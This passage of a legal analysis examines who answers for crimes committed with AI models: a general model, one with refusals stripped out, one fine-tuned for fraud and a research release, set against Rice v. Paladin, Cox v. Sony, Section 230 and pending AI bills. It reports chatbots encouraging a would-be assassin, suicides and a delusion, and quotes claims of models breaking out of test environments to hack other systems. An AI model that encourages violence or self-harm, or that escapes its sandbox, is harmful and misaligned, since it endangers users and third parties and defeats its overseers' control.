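Britain may already have a law that covers that version. Under the little-used Serious Crime Act 2007, a person commits an offence by doing something capable of assisting a crime, either intending to assist it or believing that someone will commit it and that the act will help. The offence applies even if nobody goes on to commit the crime. Hall gives the example of a person who creates a model designed to write bomb-making manuals, believing that someone will use it for that. The user would break section 58, so the creator would be guilty of assisting, even without wanting anyone to get hurt.

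This goes well beyond the knowledge limb of 842(p), because the creator does not have to know who the user is. It could also cover Model D's researcher, who believes that some downloader will misuse the file. The researcher would have to rely on the Act's defence of reasonable conduct. Hall himself warns of overcriminalisation, because section 58 already applies long before any attack and the 2007 Act would punish people one step earlier.

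Hall considers chatbots that radicalise their users the hardest problem. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen, and it replied approvingly. He then took a crossbow to Windsor Castle to carry out the plan. When Hall wrote, he knew of no other case in which a chatbot had apparently discussed an attack with the person planning it. Such a chatbot can be dangerous without giving practical instructions, so section 58 does not cover what it says.

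Hall therefore proposes that the government consider a new offence for programs built to stir up racial hatred. He favours "tools-type liability", which would target particularly risky programs but not general models. Prosecutors would not have to trace an attack to a conversation, but they would have to prove what the program was for. That should be easy if the maker advertises a chatbot as a race-hater, and harder if the maker calls it satire, as some did with the terrorist chatbots Hall tried out. In the United States, courts would probably strike down such an offence if the First Amendment covers chatbot output, because the offence would single out one viewpoint and would not require imminent violence.

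## Suing the publisher: the Hit Man case

Only a prosecutor can bring a charge under a law like section 842(p), and only for the crimes it covers, but victims can sue on their own. The best-known American attempt to make a publisher pay for a reader's crime is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, which arose from James Perry's three murders.

### The murders and the manual

On the night of 3 March 1993, Perry broke into a house in Maryland and killed Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders. Trevor had received a settlement of about $2 million after an accident left him paralysed. His father, Lawrence Horn, would inherit the money if Trevor and Mildred both died, and had hired Perry to kill them.

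Fourteen months earlier, Perry had ordered two books by mail from Paladin Press, a small Colorado publisher. One was about silencers, and the other was *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, which cost $10 and appeared under the pseudonym Rex Feral. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, some people believe the author was a Florida woman who first wrote the book as a crime novel.

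Investigators found a copy of *Hit Man* in Perry's apartment. The crime matched the book in many details, from how Perry dealt with his client to how he got rid of the gun. The victims' families sued Paladin and its president in federal court for aiding and abetting the murders.

### What Paladin conceded

Paladin asked for summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial if one side would win even if the judge resolved every disputed fact in the other side's favour. To get a ruling on the First Amendment alone, it agreed with the families on a statement of facts. Paladin conceded that it had marketed its books to attract and assist criminals, that it "intended and had knowledge" that criminals would use them to plan and carry out contract killings, and that it had assisted Perry in these murders by selling him the books.

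Paladin made the concessions only for this motion and kept the right to contest them later. Akselrud (1999) explains in *Hit Man* that Paladin's lawyers wanted a quick ruling without a trial or a search through the company's files. Hauprich suggests in *A Triple Homicide, a Book Publisher, and the First Amendment* that Paladin may also have had too much faith in the First Amendment.

The district court's opinion also set out agreed facts that helped Paladin. The company had no specific knowledge of what Perry and Horn were planning, and it also sold to crime writers and police officers. Christopher Arthur, by contrast, was later convicted because he knew of one customer's plans. The families' case depended on Paladin's general purpose of helping any of its unknown customers who were killers.

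### Dismissal, reversal and settlement

The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported that, at a hearing in July 1996, the trial judge asked how the manual differed from violent television and rap music, which the First Amendment protects. He dismissed the case in late August, according to its article *'Hit man manual' publisher wins dismissal in murder case* (1996). Applying *Brandenburg*, he found that nothing in the book told readers to kill anyone immediately, and Perry had waited a year. Only one buyer was known to have used the book for murder.

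The judge also believed that Maryland did not allow civil suits for aiding and abetting. Both sides told him the next day that it did. He amended his opinion but kept the result.

In November 1997 the Fourth Circuit reversed the dismissal and sent the case back for trial. The Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal in April 1998, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it. In May 1999, shortly before the trial, Paladin's insurer settled with the families and Paladin agreed to stop selling the book, so no jury decided whether the company was liable. Akselrud had warned that a suit like this would put a small publisher out of business, but Paladin, which was insured, stayed in business until 2017. Used copies of *Hit Man* also remained on sale.

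### Helping a crime with words

Judge Michael Luttig, who wrote the Fourth Circuit's opinion, started from the widely accepted rule that the First Amendment does not excuse crimes such as blackmail and perjury just because people commit them with words. Courts had upheld the convictions of tax protesters who showed audiences how to file false returns, even when they did so at political meetings.

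Those protesters spoke to their listeners in person, whereas Paladin never met Perry. Luttig's closest precedent was a Ninth Circuit decision about a man who sold drug-making instructions by post to customers he had never met. That decision supports Luttig somewhat less than he suggested, because it was about a police search and not a conviction, but his reasoning doesn't depend on it. He wrote that if a large audience were a defence, a publisher could print plans for assassinating the President, admit to hoping that someone would use them, and go unpunished.

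Luttig then held that *Brandenburg* did not protect the manual, because it contained instructions rather than advocacy. He thought the detail was so complete that it was "as if the instructor were literally present" at the murder. Akselrud objects that the manual's author also argued that society needs hit men, which makes the book partly a political manifesto. Luttig thought such passages were too few and isolated to matter. He was surely right, since otherwise anyone could protect a murder manual by adding a political preface.

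Akselrud's better objection is that Luttig relied on criminal cases to decide a civil one. Civil liability can require much less than purpose. As Luttig described the traditional rule, a person may have to pay for a crime that was merely the natural consequence of what he did. On that standard, the publisher of a chemistry textbook could be liable for a poisoning. The objection may sound odd at first, because it would let the state imprison a publisher whom the victims could not sue. Akselrud accepts that a criminal court might have found Paladin guilty.

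Luttig guarded against this by making an allowance for publishers who merely foresee misuse. He did not have to say how far the allowance goes, because Paladin had conceded that it intended the misuse.

### Inferring purpose from content and marketing

Paladin later explained that by "intended" it had meant only that it knew criminals would be among its buyers. The trial judge accepted this. Luttig did not, because one side cannot rewrite a joint statement on its own. He added that a jury could find a criminal purpose even without the concession, from four kinds of evidence taken together:

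- The book described itself as an instruction book on murder.
- The author encouraged readers to kill and assured them that they would feel no guilt.
- The catalogue promised to reveal how to "get in, do the job and get out without getting caught".
- The book had no genuine use except to help murderers.

This part of the opinion became important in 2001, when the victims of an attempted contract killing sued Paladin in Oregon and the company made no concessions. The First Amendment Encyclopedia reports that the judge still let the case proceed because the book's content and marketing made its purpose clear. Paladin's insurer settled that case too.

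The catalogue entry ended with "For academic study only", and the book itself warned of severe penalties for illegal weapons. Akselrud would take the book's warning at face value, so that judges don't have to guess at hidden meanings. Luttig thought a jury could read the catalogue's disclaimer as a joke meant to tempt buyers. A disclaimer is easy to print, so it is weak evidence of what a publisher wants.

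Luttig was less convincing about who bought the book. Customers had to send for a catalogue, often through an advertisement in a magazine such as *Soldier of Fortune*, and then order by post. He thought a jury could conclude from this that the book reached only people who were considering murder or were highly susceptible to it. But even if some killings never came to light, nearly all of the 13,000 buyers must have bought it for another reason, probably curiosity or fantasy. Paladin may have known this and may have wanted only to sell ten-dollar books to people who like to imagine themselves as assassins.

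Paladin's lawyer, Lee Levine, told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that the judges had let their dislike of the book decide the case. That criticism is unfair to most of the opinion, but it has some merit where Luttig dismissed the idea that law-abiding people might find the manual entertaining. Entertainment is the most likely explanation for most of the book's sales.

### Novels, textbooks and news reports

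Television networks, newspapers and book publishers supported Paladin. They warned that if the families could sue, so could anyone hurt by a criminal who had copied a film, a song or a news report.

Luttig answered that the makers of such works almost never want anyone to imitate the crimes in them, and that their real purpose is usually obvious. He assumed that a news report could never make its publisher liable. He gave less protection to manuals on activities that are lawful at least in some circumstances, but he expected that suits over them would hardly ever reach a jury without strong evidence that the publisher wanted crimes to be committed.

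*American Constitutionalism* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013), a casebook for students, gives some harder examples. In one, a man shows a friend how to make a pipe bomb while they are clearing tree stumps from a field, and the friend later uses one to injure somebody. On Luttig's reasoning, the man should not be liable unless he wanted his friend to hurt someone.

It would probably matter if the same detailed instructions were part of a story, which is another question in the casebook. If *Hit Man* really began as a novel, much of its information might have been protected in that form. A cautious publisher could therefore keep the instructions, cut the encouragement and add a plot, so the ruling works best against publishers who are open about their aims.

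Luttig's safeguards also take effect only after somebody has sued. A plaintiff who alleges a criminal purpose may get to search a publisher's correspondence for evidence of it, and the publisher has to pay lawyers even if there is no such evidence. Fagan (2000), in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, defends liability for murder manuals, but only where the publisher actually intended to assist crime. That rule would protect honest publishers from losing at trial, but not from the legal costs of reaching trial.

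### Suits without a criminal purpose

In most other lawsuits over dangerous publications, nobody could say that the publisher wanted the harm. In 1981 *Hustler* magazine described a sexual practice that can kill, and warned readers not to try it. A 14-year-old boy tried it and died. A jury awarded damages to his mother and to the friend who found him, but in *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine* (1987) the Fifth Circuit reversed the verdict. The plaintiffs had argued incitement, and the court found that the article did not urge anyone to try the practice.

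Akselrud presents *Herceg* as conflicting with Luttig's ruling. The two are in some tension, because the Fifth Circuit applied *Brandenburg* to a text that was not political. But the boy's family would probably have lost in the Fourth Circuit too, because *Hustler* did not want its readers to die and there was no crime for it to assist.

*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) was about false information. Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick wild mushrooms, ate a poisonous kind and needed liver transplants. They argued that the book was a defective product. Other courts had accepted a similar argument against makers of aeronautical charts whose errors had contributed to plane crashes. The Ninth Circuit rejected the comparison because it saw the charts as technical tools, unlike a guidebook. Judge Krause later drew the same distinction in the printable-gun case. The Ninth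 Circuit added that software that fails to do what its designers intended might also count as a product.

A court might well treat model weights as a product, like the chart. That would help a victim of Model C, the model fine-tuned for one crime, less than it seems. The charts and the mushroom guide did harm because they were wrong, but Model C, like Perry's manual, is dangerous because it works. A defective-product claim suits Model A better, if its developer meant it to refuse criminal requests and it failed to.

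In *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune Magazine* (1992), the victims won without proving that the magazine had a criminal purpose. The magazine had printed a "gun for hire" advertisement from a man who offered his services as a mercenary and said he would consider all jobs. A man used the advertisement to hire killers, who murdered his business partner, Richard Braun, and wounded Braun's son. The Eleventh Circuit upheld an award of about $4.4 million for negligence. It held that a publisher is liable if an advertisement on its face presents a clearly identifiable, unreasonable risk of violent crime, but that publishers do not have to investigate their advertisers.

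*Braun* concerned commercial advertising, which the First Amendment protects less than it protects books. The precedent might help a victim sue a magazine that printed an advertisement for Model C. Websites are better protected, because federal law shields them from most claims over what their users post.

### Models C, D and B

The seller of Model C is unlikely to sign a statement like Paladin's, so a victim would have to prove the seller's purpose from other evidence, starting with his advertisement. A seller who promises in a criminal forum that his model writes emails no bank customer will suspect promotes crime at least as openly as Paladin's catalogue did. His customers are also a narrower group than Paladin's, since few novelists would join such a forum for research.

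Training data would help to prove what the seller made the model to do, and the families had no evidence of this kind. Someone had to choose the examples, and a collection made up almost entirely of successful frauds is hard to explain as an accident. The price may also help, because customers who pay far more than an ordinary chatbot costs are presumably paying for something that ordinary chatbots refuse to do. A share of the stolen money would be much stronger evidence, because the seller would then earn nothing unless the crimes succeeded.

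Luttig was most confident about crimes that are wrong in themselves, such as murder, and that the government has an indisputable interest in preventing. His reasoning should cover models that help people commit fraud or child abuse, but might not cover one that helps them evade a licensing rule. The Supreme Court has also narrowed liability for aiding crimes since 1997, though mainly for suppliers who do not single out criminals. Collecting damages may be a greater obstacle, because a seller who uses an alias, unlike Paladin, is unlikely to have an insurer.

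Model D is the same file as Model C, so it has the same training data. That data is still evidence of what the model can do, but no longer of why this researcher published it. A victim could prove that the researcher knew some downloaders would commit fraud, but that might not be enough. The researcher should not rely on a "for research only" label, given how Luttig treated Paladin's disclaimer. Checking who gets the weights would be far more persuasive, because it takes some effort and keeps out the people the researcher claims not to want.

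Suing the publisher of Model B, a general model with its refusals removed, would be harder still. The model has many lawful uses, and the label "uncensored" appeals to novelists as well as criminals. It resembles the manuals on sometimes-lawful activities that Luttig expected to stay out of court. A victim would need further evidence, such as private messages in which the publisher encouraged a fraudster.

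### Causation when the answer has one reader

Every copy of *Hit Man* was the same, so the families could compare its pages with the evidence from the murders. Luttig thought the matches alone would let a jury find that the book had helped Perry. But a model gives different answers to different people, so a victim has to show which model the criminal used, what it produced and what part its answers played in the crime.

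If the seller runs Model C on his own server, he may have kept records that a court can order him to hand over. If the criminal ran it at home, the only record may be on the criminal's computer. Experts could give the model the same request many times. Its answers might vary, but the trials would show how often it gives that kind of help. A publisher may also reply that somebody else altered the copy the criminal used, which is plausible because so many people modify and repost models.

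Victims of fraud usually have the message that deceived them as evidence, but it may prove very little about which model wrote it if a dozen others could have written it.

The victim must also show that the help was substantial. People who aid a crime normally can't excuse themselves by saying the criminal could have found help elsewhere. But a seller could argue that his model contributed almost nothing, because the customer chose the victim, described the plan and asked the questions. That argument is weak if the model drafted the messages, and stronger if it only corrected their spelling.

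An answer tailored to the user can also help the victim's case. Luttig's image of an instructor at the reader's side was an exaggeration for a printed book, but it nearly describes a model that explains why the user's last attempt failed and suggests another. C's seller could object that he never saw the conversation, whereas Paladin had published every word that Perry read. But Paladin had never heard of Perry's victims, and their families relied on its wish to help contract killers in general, together with the help that one of them received.

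That reasoning is weaker if a customer uses the model for a different crime from the one its seller intended. Fagan would hold a publisher responsible only for harm from the proper use of a manual. Under that rule, a man who sells a model for defrauding banks would have to compensate the victims of that fraud, but not someone a customer used the model to stalk.

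## When the supplier of a tool answers for its users

Paladin conceded, at least for the purposes of one motion, that it wanted to help killers. Companies that make general-purpose tools almost never admit this, but people have still sued the makers of video recorders, file-sharing programs, social media and guns over what their customers did. The U.S. Supreme Court has decided five leading cases of this sort since 1984, and in the last three every justice agreed that the supplier should win.

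### What aiding and abetting requires

Aiding and abetting requires that someone else commit a wrong and that the defendant give substantial help with the required mental state. In federal criminal law, the helper must intend the crime to succeed. Many state courts require less in civil cases. They follow the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, under which a helper can be liable for giving substantial help to someone they knew was doing wrong.

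Shopkeepers pose a problem for these rules because they sell ordinary goods to people they may suspect of unlawful plans. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, describes a 1911 case about a silent film of *Ben-Hur*. The Kalem Company had made the film without permission and sold it to middlemen, and theatres then infringed the copyright by showing it. The Supreme Court said that a liquor seller's "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" of a buyer's unlawful plans would not make the seller responsible. But it held Kalem responsible because the company had made the film especially for the infringing use and advertised it for that use.

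Congress wrote both ideas into patent law in 1952. A company is liable if it actively induces others to infringe a patent. It is also liable if it sells a component that it knows to be "especially made or especially adapted" for infringement, unless the component is an ordinary article of commerce with substantial lawful uses.

### Video recorders and file-sharing

Universal and Disney sued Sony because people used its Betamax video recorder to copy television programmes. The justices first voted 5–4 against Sony, but Justice Sandra Day O'Connor had second thoughts, and after hearing the case again, the Court ruled 5–4 for Sony in January 1984. The majority borrowed from patent law and held that selling copying equipment is lawful if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The big sports leagues had testified that they didn't mind people recording games. Fred Rogers,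 the children's television host, had testified that he was glad parents could record his show and watch it with their children.

Ochoa points out that the *Sony* majority phrased its test three different ways in three consecutive sentences. The product had to be "widely used" for legitimate purposes, merely "capable of" substantial lawful uses, or capable of "commercially significant" ones. Almost any AI model is capable of lawful uses, but a criminal chatbot may not be widely used for them.

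Grokster and StreamCast distributed programs that let people swap music and films directly. Once someone had the program, the companies couldn't control what that person did with it. They relied on *Sony* because people could also use the programs to swap files lawfully. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled against them unanimously. It explained that *Sony* only stops courts from presuming an intent to cause infringement from the design or sale alone of a product with substantial lawful uses. If other evidence shows that a company distributed its product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright", the company is liable for its users' infringement.

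The Court had three kinds of evidence. The companies had courted former users of Napster, a similar service that had shut down because it couldn't comply with a court order. They had not tried to develop a filter. Their advertising revenue also grew with use of the software, and most of that use was infringing. The Court cautioned that neither the missing filter nor the companies' knowledge that many users were breaking the law would have been enough by itself.

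### Social media and guns

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an attack on New Year's Day 2017, when a gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an American anti-terrorism statute, arguing that the companies knew the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money and had not done enough to remove the group.

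Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for a unanimous Court, held that the companies had not aided the attack. They had given the Islamic State the same service they gave everyone else, and their recommendation software matched its videos to interested users just as it did with cooking videos. Nobody had alleged that the gunman used the platforms to plan the attack. Thomas treated knowledge and assistance as a sliding scale, so a defendant who gives very direct help may be liable on weaker evidence of knowledge, and vice versa.

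He left room for holding suppliers liable when they offer routine goods in an unusual way or when their goods are especially dangerous. His example was a drug company that in the 1930s mailed a country doctor far more morphine than any normal practice could use. The Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiracy in 1943. The seller of Model C, the model fine-tuned for one crime, resembles that company much more than it resembles Twitter.

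In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico sued American gun makers over guns that traffickers take across the border. A federal statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, but not if the maker knowingly broke a law on gun sales. Mexico argued that the makers had done so by aiding American dealers who sold illegally to traffickers. It alleged that they knew some dealers did this and kept supplying them through distributors.

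Justice Elena Kagan, again for a unanimous Court, found that Mexico had not plausibly alleged aiding and abetting. Mexico did not identify in its complaint any particular illegal sale that the manufacturers had helped with. Kagan reasoned that an ordinary merchant who knows some of his goods will end up in criminal hands is not an accomplice unless he also does something to promote the crime. Mexico had argued that guns with Spanish names, such as a pistol called the Super El Jefe, showed that the makers were courting the cartels, but Kagan answered that many law-abiding Americans like such guns too.

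### Cox v. Sony

Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, according to the National Law Review, a company working for Sony and other music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices that linked subscribers' accounts to illegal file-sharing. Cox's thirteen-step policy began with polite warnings and ended with disconnection. In that time, Cox disconnected 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

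A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. The Fourth Circuit ordered a new trial on damages but agreed that Cox was liable. Cox wanted the monthly fees, so it had kept serving particular subscribers whom it expected to infringe again.

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed. Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended them to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Cox had done neither. It had discouraged infringement, though not very hard, and people use internet access for many other things.

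Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting liability to two grounds. She found no such limit in *Sony* or *Grokster* and would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting as well. Under that approach, a court can sometimes infer intent when a defendant went ahead knowing the result was substantially certain. She thought Cox did not know enough, because a notice identified only an account, and anyone in a household, hospital or university hall might have been using it. Sotomayor also complained that the majority had made a federal statute pointless. The statute shields internet providers if they have a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers, but a provider that faces no liability does not need the shield.

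In *Getting Online Copyright Right* (2026), Christopher Cotropia and James Gibson accuse the majority of mangling the ordinary meaning of "intent". Ochoa makes the more practical criticism that Thomas treated a service like a product. Sony had no further contact with buyers after selling them a video recorder, but Cox dealt with its subscribers every month and could have stopped serving them. The same reasoning would apply to a company that runs a chatbot, and such a company can often read what its customers are planning.

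*Cox* interprets copyright law, so courts can follow it only by analogy when deciding whether a company must answer for a customer's fraud or murder. It has not displaced the rule even in trademark law, where a 1982 Supreme Court decision makes a manufacturer liable if it keeps supplying someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing. The Twitter and gun cases are closer to crimes committed with AI, but they too interpreted federal statutes, so a state court hearing a claim under state law can keep a rule based on knowledge. Still, lawyers will certainly cite *Cox*. Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, imagines it being cited in disputes over "errant AI actors" whose makers did not design them to misbehave.

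### The four models under inducement and tailoring

If courts borrow the rule from *Cox*, the developer of Model A, the general model, is well protected. It sells a service with many lawful uses and trains the model to refuse criminal requests, which is a more serious effort than Cox's warnings. Knowing that some customers get round the refusals would not make it liable. Sotomayor's approach would leave one gap in that protection. A chatbot account usually has one user, and the conversation may reveal what that user intends, so a developer that reads of a planned murder and lets the model go on helping knows far more than Cox did.

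Model B, the general model with its refusals removed, is the disputed case. A victim would compare its publisher to Grokster, which sought users Napster could no longer serve, much as B's publisher seeks people whom other models have refused. B's publisher also took the affirmative step of removing a filter, whereas Grokster only failed to build one. But most of Napster's users had come for free music, while the people whom chatbots refuse include novelists and security testers. Kagan's answer about the Super El Jefe also applies quite well to the word "uncensored". Many publishers give such models away and earn nothing from any crime. On this evidence B's publisher would probably win, though a few posts recommending the model to fraudsters could change the result.

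The seller of Model C could be liable under both tests. Advertising a fraud model to fraudsters is clearly inducement. If the advertisements were vague or have disappeared, a victim can still rely on tailoring, because the model file itself is evidence of what the seller made it to do.

D's researcher has induced nobody, but the file is the same as C's, and the researcher knows what it was adapted for. Taken literally, the tailoring test would treat the two publishers alike. That seems wrong, since the *Cox* majority presented tailoring as a way to prove intent and the researcher intends to help defenders. The researcher would fare better under ordinary aiding and abetting law, because a court could consider the paper, the intended readers and the precautions. So the *Cox* rule could widen this researcher's liability, even though it narrows liability for nearly every other supplier.

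### Lawful uses of a fine-tuned model

A model fine-tuned for fraud usually still answers questions about cooking or history, because the fine-tuning leaves much of its other behaviour unchanged. C's seller could argue that these are substantial lawful uses, and he has a point if "capable of" has its ordinary meaning.

Patent courts have heard similar arguments. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that handles patent cases, held in 2008 that a supplier cannot escape liability by building an infringing component into a larger product that also has separate, lawful functions. The next year it held that a lawful use does not count as substantial if it is "unusual, far-fetched, illusory, impractical, occasional, aberrant, or experimental". Asking about cooking would be a far-fetched use of a chatbot bought from a criminal, because ordinary chatbots answer such questions better for free.

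A court that followed these decisions would compare Model C with the public model its seller started from to see what the fine-tuning added. Sometimes the additions are in a small separate file, called an adapter, which the user loads on top of the original model. That file corresponds closely to the infringing component. More often the changes are spread through all the weights and nobody can separate them, but experts can still test the two models side by side.

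The comparison gets difficult when the added ability has a lawful use. Suppose the seller trained the model to write warm, personal messages that persuade strangers to reply. Charities and salespeople want that as well as fraudsters. If the training examples were all genuine fraudulent messages that impersonated banks, the lawful explanation is hard to believe. If they were a mixture of sales letters and fraudulent messages, the design alone might not prove much, and the victim would need the advertisements as evidence. C's seller could also point to D's researcher, who lawfully studies the same weights. A court might dismiss that use as occasional or experimental, and C's customers are not paying to study the weights anyway.

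### Lawsuits against chatbot companies

Nearly all the suits against AI developers so far concern general models. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI for negligence, defective design and failure to warn. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discussed methods with him. OpenAI answered that he had misused the product in breach of its terms. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November, over suicides and psychological harm.

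In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Adams was an elderly woman in Connecticut whose son had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusion that she was plotting against him. The suit over the Florida State University shooting is closer to the theory in the Hit Man case, since Navaroli describes the allegation as aiding and abetting a mass shooting. That suit was still at an early stage in July 2026.

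In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions to children. The FTC issued the orders for a study and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

The most informative ruling is still Judge Conway's in *Garcia*, the case about a teenager's death that ended in a settlement. Besides ruling on speech and product design, she let a negligence claim go ahead and refused to dismiss a claim that Google had aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing. But the aiding claim was about one company helping another market an unsafe product, not about a chatbot helping its user.

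Aiding and abetting fits few of these cases. When a user dies by suicide, there is usually no crime or civil wrong that the company could have aided. When a user kills someone else, there is a crime, but the company is very unlikely to have wanted it. In negligence, the question is only whether the company took reasonable care, which is presumably why the families rely on it and on product liability.

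### Does Section 230 protect a model's own answers?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects a social network, for example, when a user posts a libel. It does not apply to federal crimes or to copyright, so it did not protect Cox or Grokster.

Section 230 does not protect a service that was responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A chatbot's answer is new text that no third party wrote, so the natural reading is that the law does not cover it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much in 2023 during argument in a case about YouTube's recommendations, and Senator Ron Wyden, who helped write the law, has said it was never meant for generative AI. Companies can reply that the user supplies the request and other people wrote the training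 data. That reply has some force when a chatbot quotes a web page, as a search engine does, but very little when the chatbot drafts a plan for one user.

The courts do not appear to have settled the point. In *Garcia* the companies relied on the First Amendment rather than Section 230. Section 230 would also be a strange defence for someone who publishes weights. The publisher of Model B altered the file, posted it as his own work, and provides no service to people who run it at home. The website that stores the file has a much better claim to protection.

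Plaintiffs can sometimes avoid Section 230 by challenging a product's design. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed a suit over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed. The suit followed a crash at over a hundred miles an hour that killed three young men. Snap had built the feature, so the claim did not depend on anything another person had posted.

### Product liability

A person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer wanted to hurt anyone. To decide whether a design is defective, courts in many states ask whether the manufacturer could reasonably have used a safer one. Courts in other states ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

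This works reasonably well against a careless developer of Model A. A victim's experts could show that better refusals, an age check or an automatic end to conversations about killing would have prevented the harm at a modest cost. The developer can make those changes, and it has money and probably insurance. It also has good defences. A court may decide that the model is not a product insofar as it gives out ideas, or that the user's deliberate crime was the real cause of the injury.

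Product liability fits a malicious developer badly, because the victim usually has to show that a safer design was possible, and no safer design of Model C would still satisfy its customers. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* allows a court to call a product defective without an alternative design if it is very dangerous and almost useless, and gives the example of an exploding cigar. A court could treat Model C the same way. But the victim would then have proved only that the product was unreasonable, even though the seller had set out to help criminals. Product liability also normally applies only to businesses that sell things, so a hobbyist who gives Model B away might escape it.

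Fine-tuning also makes it unclear who counts as the manufacturer. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would class AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that this would rule out arguments based on Section 230. A summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee defines a developer to include anyone who "substantially modifies" a system, even for personal use. B's publisher would probably count as a developer, since removing the refusals changes what the model will do for a criminal more than almost any other modification.

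The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, has drafted a model state law that treats the original developer as the manufacturer unless a third party has substantially altered the model. That is fair to the original developer, but it could leave a victim of Model B with a claim only against a student. The institute's second model law would instead hold the original developer liable for five years, even without fault, for foreseeable catastrophic harm from weights it had released, including altered versions. A developer facing that risk might well decide not to release its weights.

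### The SAFE AI Act and other bills

On 19 November 2026, two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would regulate the most advanced models. The act would require safety plans and incident reports, impose civil penalties and leave states free to adopt stronger rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). According to Transformer's article on the strongest AI bills, it would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

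That rule covers a situation the Supreme Court's cases do not. Jacobs complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". When a model does that on its own, nobody intended the act, and no person has committed a crime that the developer could have aided. The rule's treatment of misuse is less clear. If "unintended" means that the developer did not intend the action, the rule might cover a fraud that a user committed with Model A. If it means that nobody intended the action, the rule would leave misuse to existing law. The rule would not cover Model C on either reading, because Model C does what its maker intended and is probably too small to count as an advanced model.

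Other proposals differ widely:

- Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking.
- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
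- A Senate discussion draft would impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, and would also repeal Section 230 after two years, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).
- A state bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), would protect developers of advanced models from liability for the gravest harms, provided they had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

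The Illinois bill would protect a careless company that had done its paperwork, but not someone who builds a model to help criminals. Product liability works best against the kind of company the bill would protect.

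## Prosecuting the makers of exploit kits and other crime software

Product liability is a poor fit for people who set out to help criminals, but prosecutors have dealt with them for well over a decade. Many of these people wrote programs for breaking into computers and left the break-ins to their customers.

### How the trade works

An exploit kit is a packaged program that uses known software flaws to break into the computers of people who visit a website. The author writes the kit and keeps it up to date. A customer rents it, attaches it to a hacked or malicious website, and chooses what it installs on visitors' computers. The customer can make money this way without understanding any of the flaws.

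Blackhole, the best-known kit, appeared in 2010 and cost $500 to $700 a month, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2016), a site run by the journalist Brian Krebs. For another $50 a month, its Russian author, Dmitry Fedotov, disguised a customer's malicious software so that antivirus programs missed it. He bought new flaws through a broker who announced a budget of $100,000, and he used some of them in a more exclusive kit that cost $10,000 a month. The Russian security company Group-IB reported that he had more than 1,000 customers and earned $50,000 a month. They can't all have been renting at full price at once, since that would have brought in at least $500,000 a month.

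Russian police arrested Fedotov in October 2013, and in April 2016 a Moscow court sentenced him to seven years in a penal colony. The court convicted him and six others of hacking, fraud and unauthorised access. Help Net Security's *Blackhole exploit kit author sentenced* reports that the group had itself broken into bank websites, so his case is a poor test of whether supplying a tool is enough to make someone guilty. Infosecurity Magazine's *Blackhole's Paunch Sentenced to 7 Years in Russian Penal Colony* puts the damage at 25 million roubles. Krebs suspected that the Russian authorities acted because some of the gangs Fedotov helped were robbing Russian banks.

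Other developers sell remote-access programs, which let someone control a computer from a distance. Company technicians also control computers this way to repair employees' laptops, so a seller can claim a lawful purpose much more easily than Fedotov could.

### Conspiracy and aiding in American law

The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to break into a computer or to damage one intentionally. It has no separate offence of writing or selling a program for either purpose. Prosecutors therefore charge the seller with aiding and abetting a customer's break-in, or with conspiring to commit one.

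Unlike an aiding charge, a conspiracy charge does not require a completed crime. Prosecutors must prove that two or more people agreed to commit the crime, that the seller knowingly joined the agreement, and that someone in the agreement took some step to carry it out.

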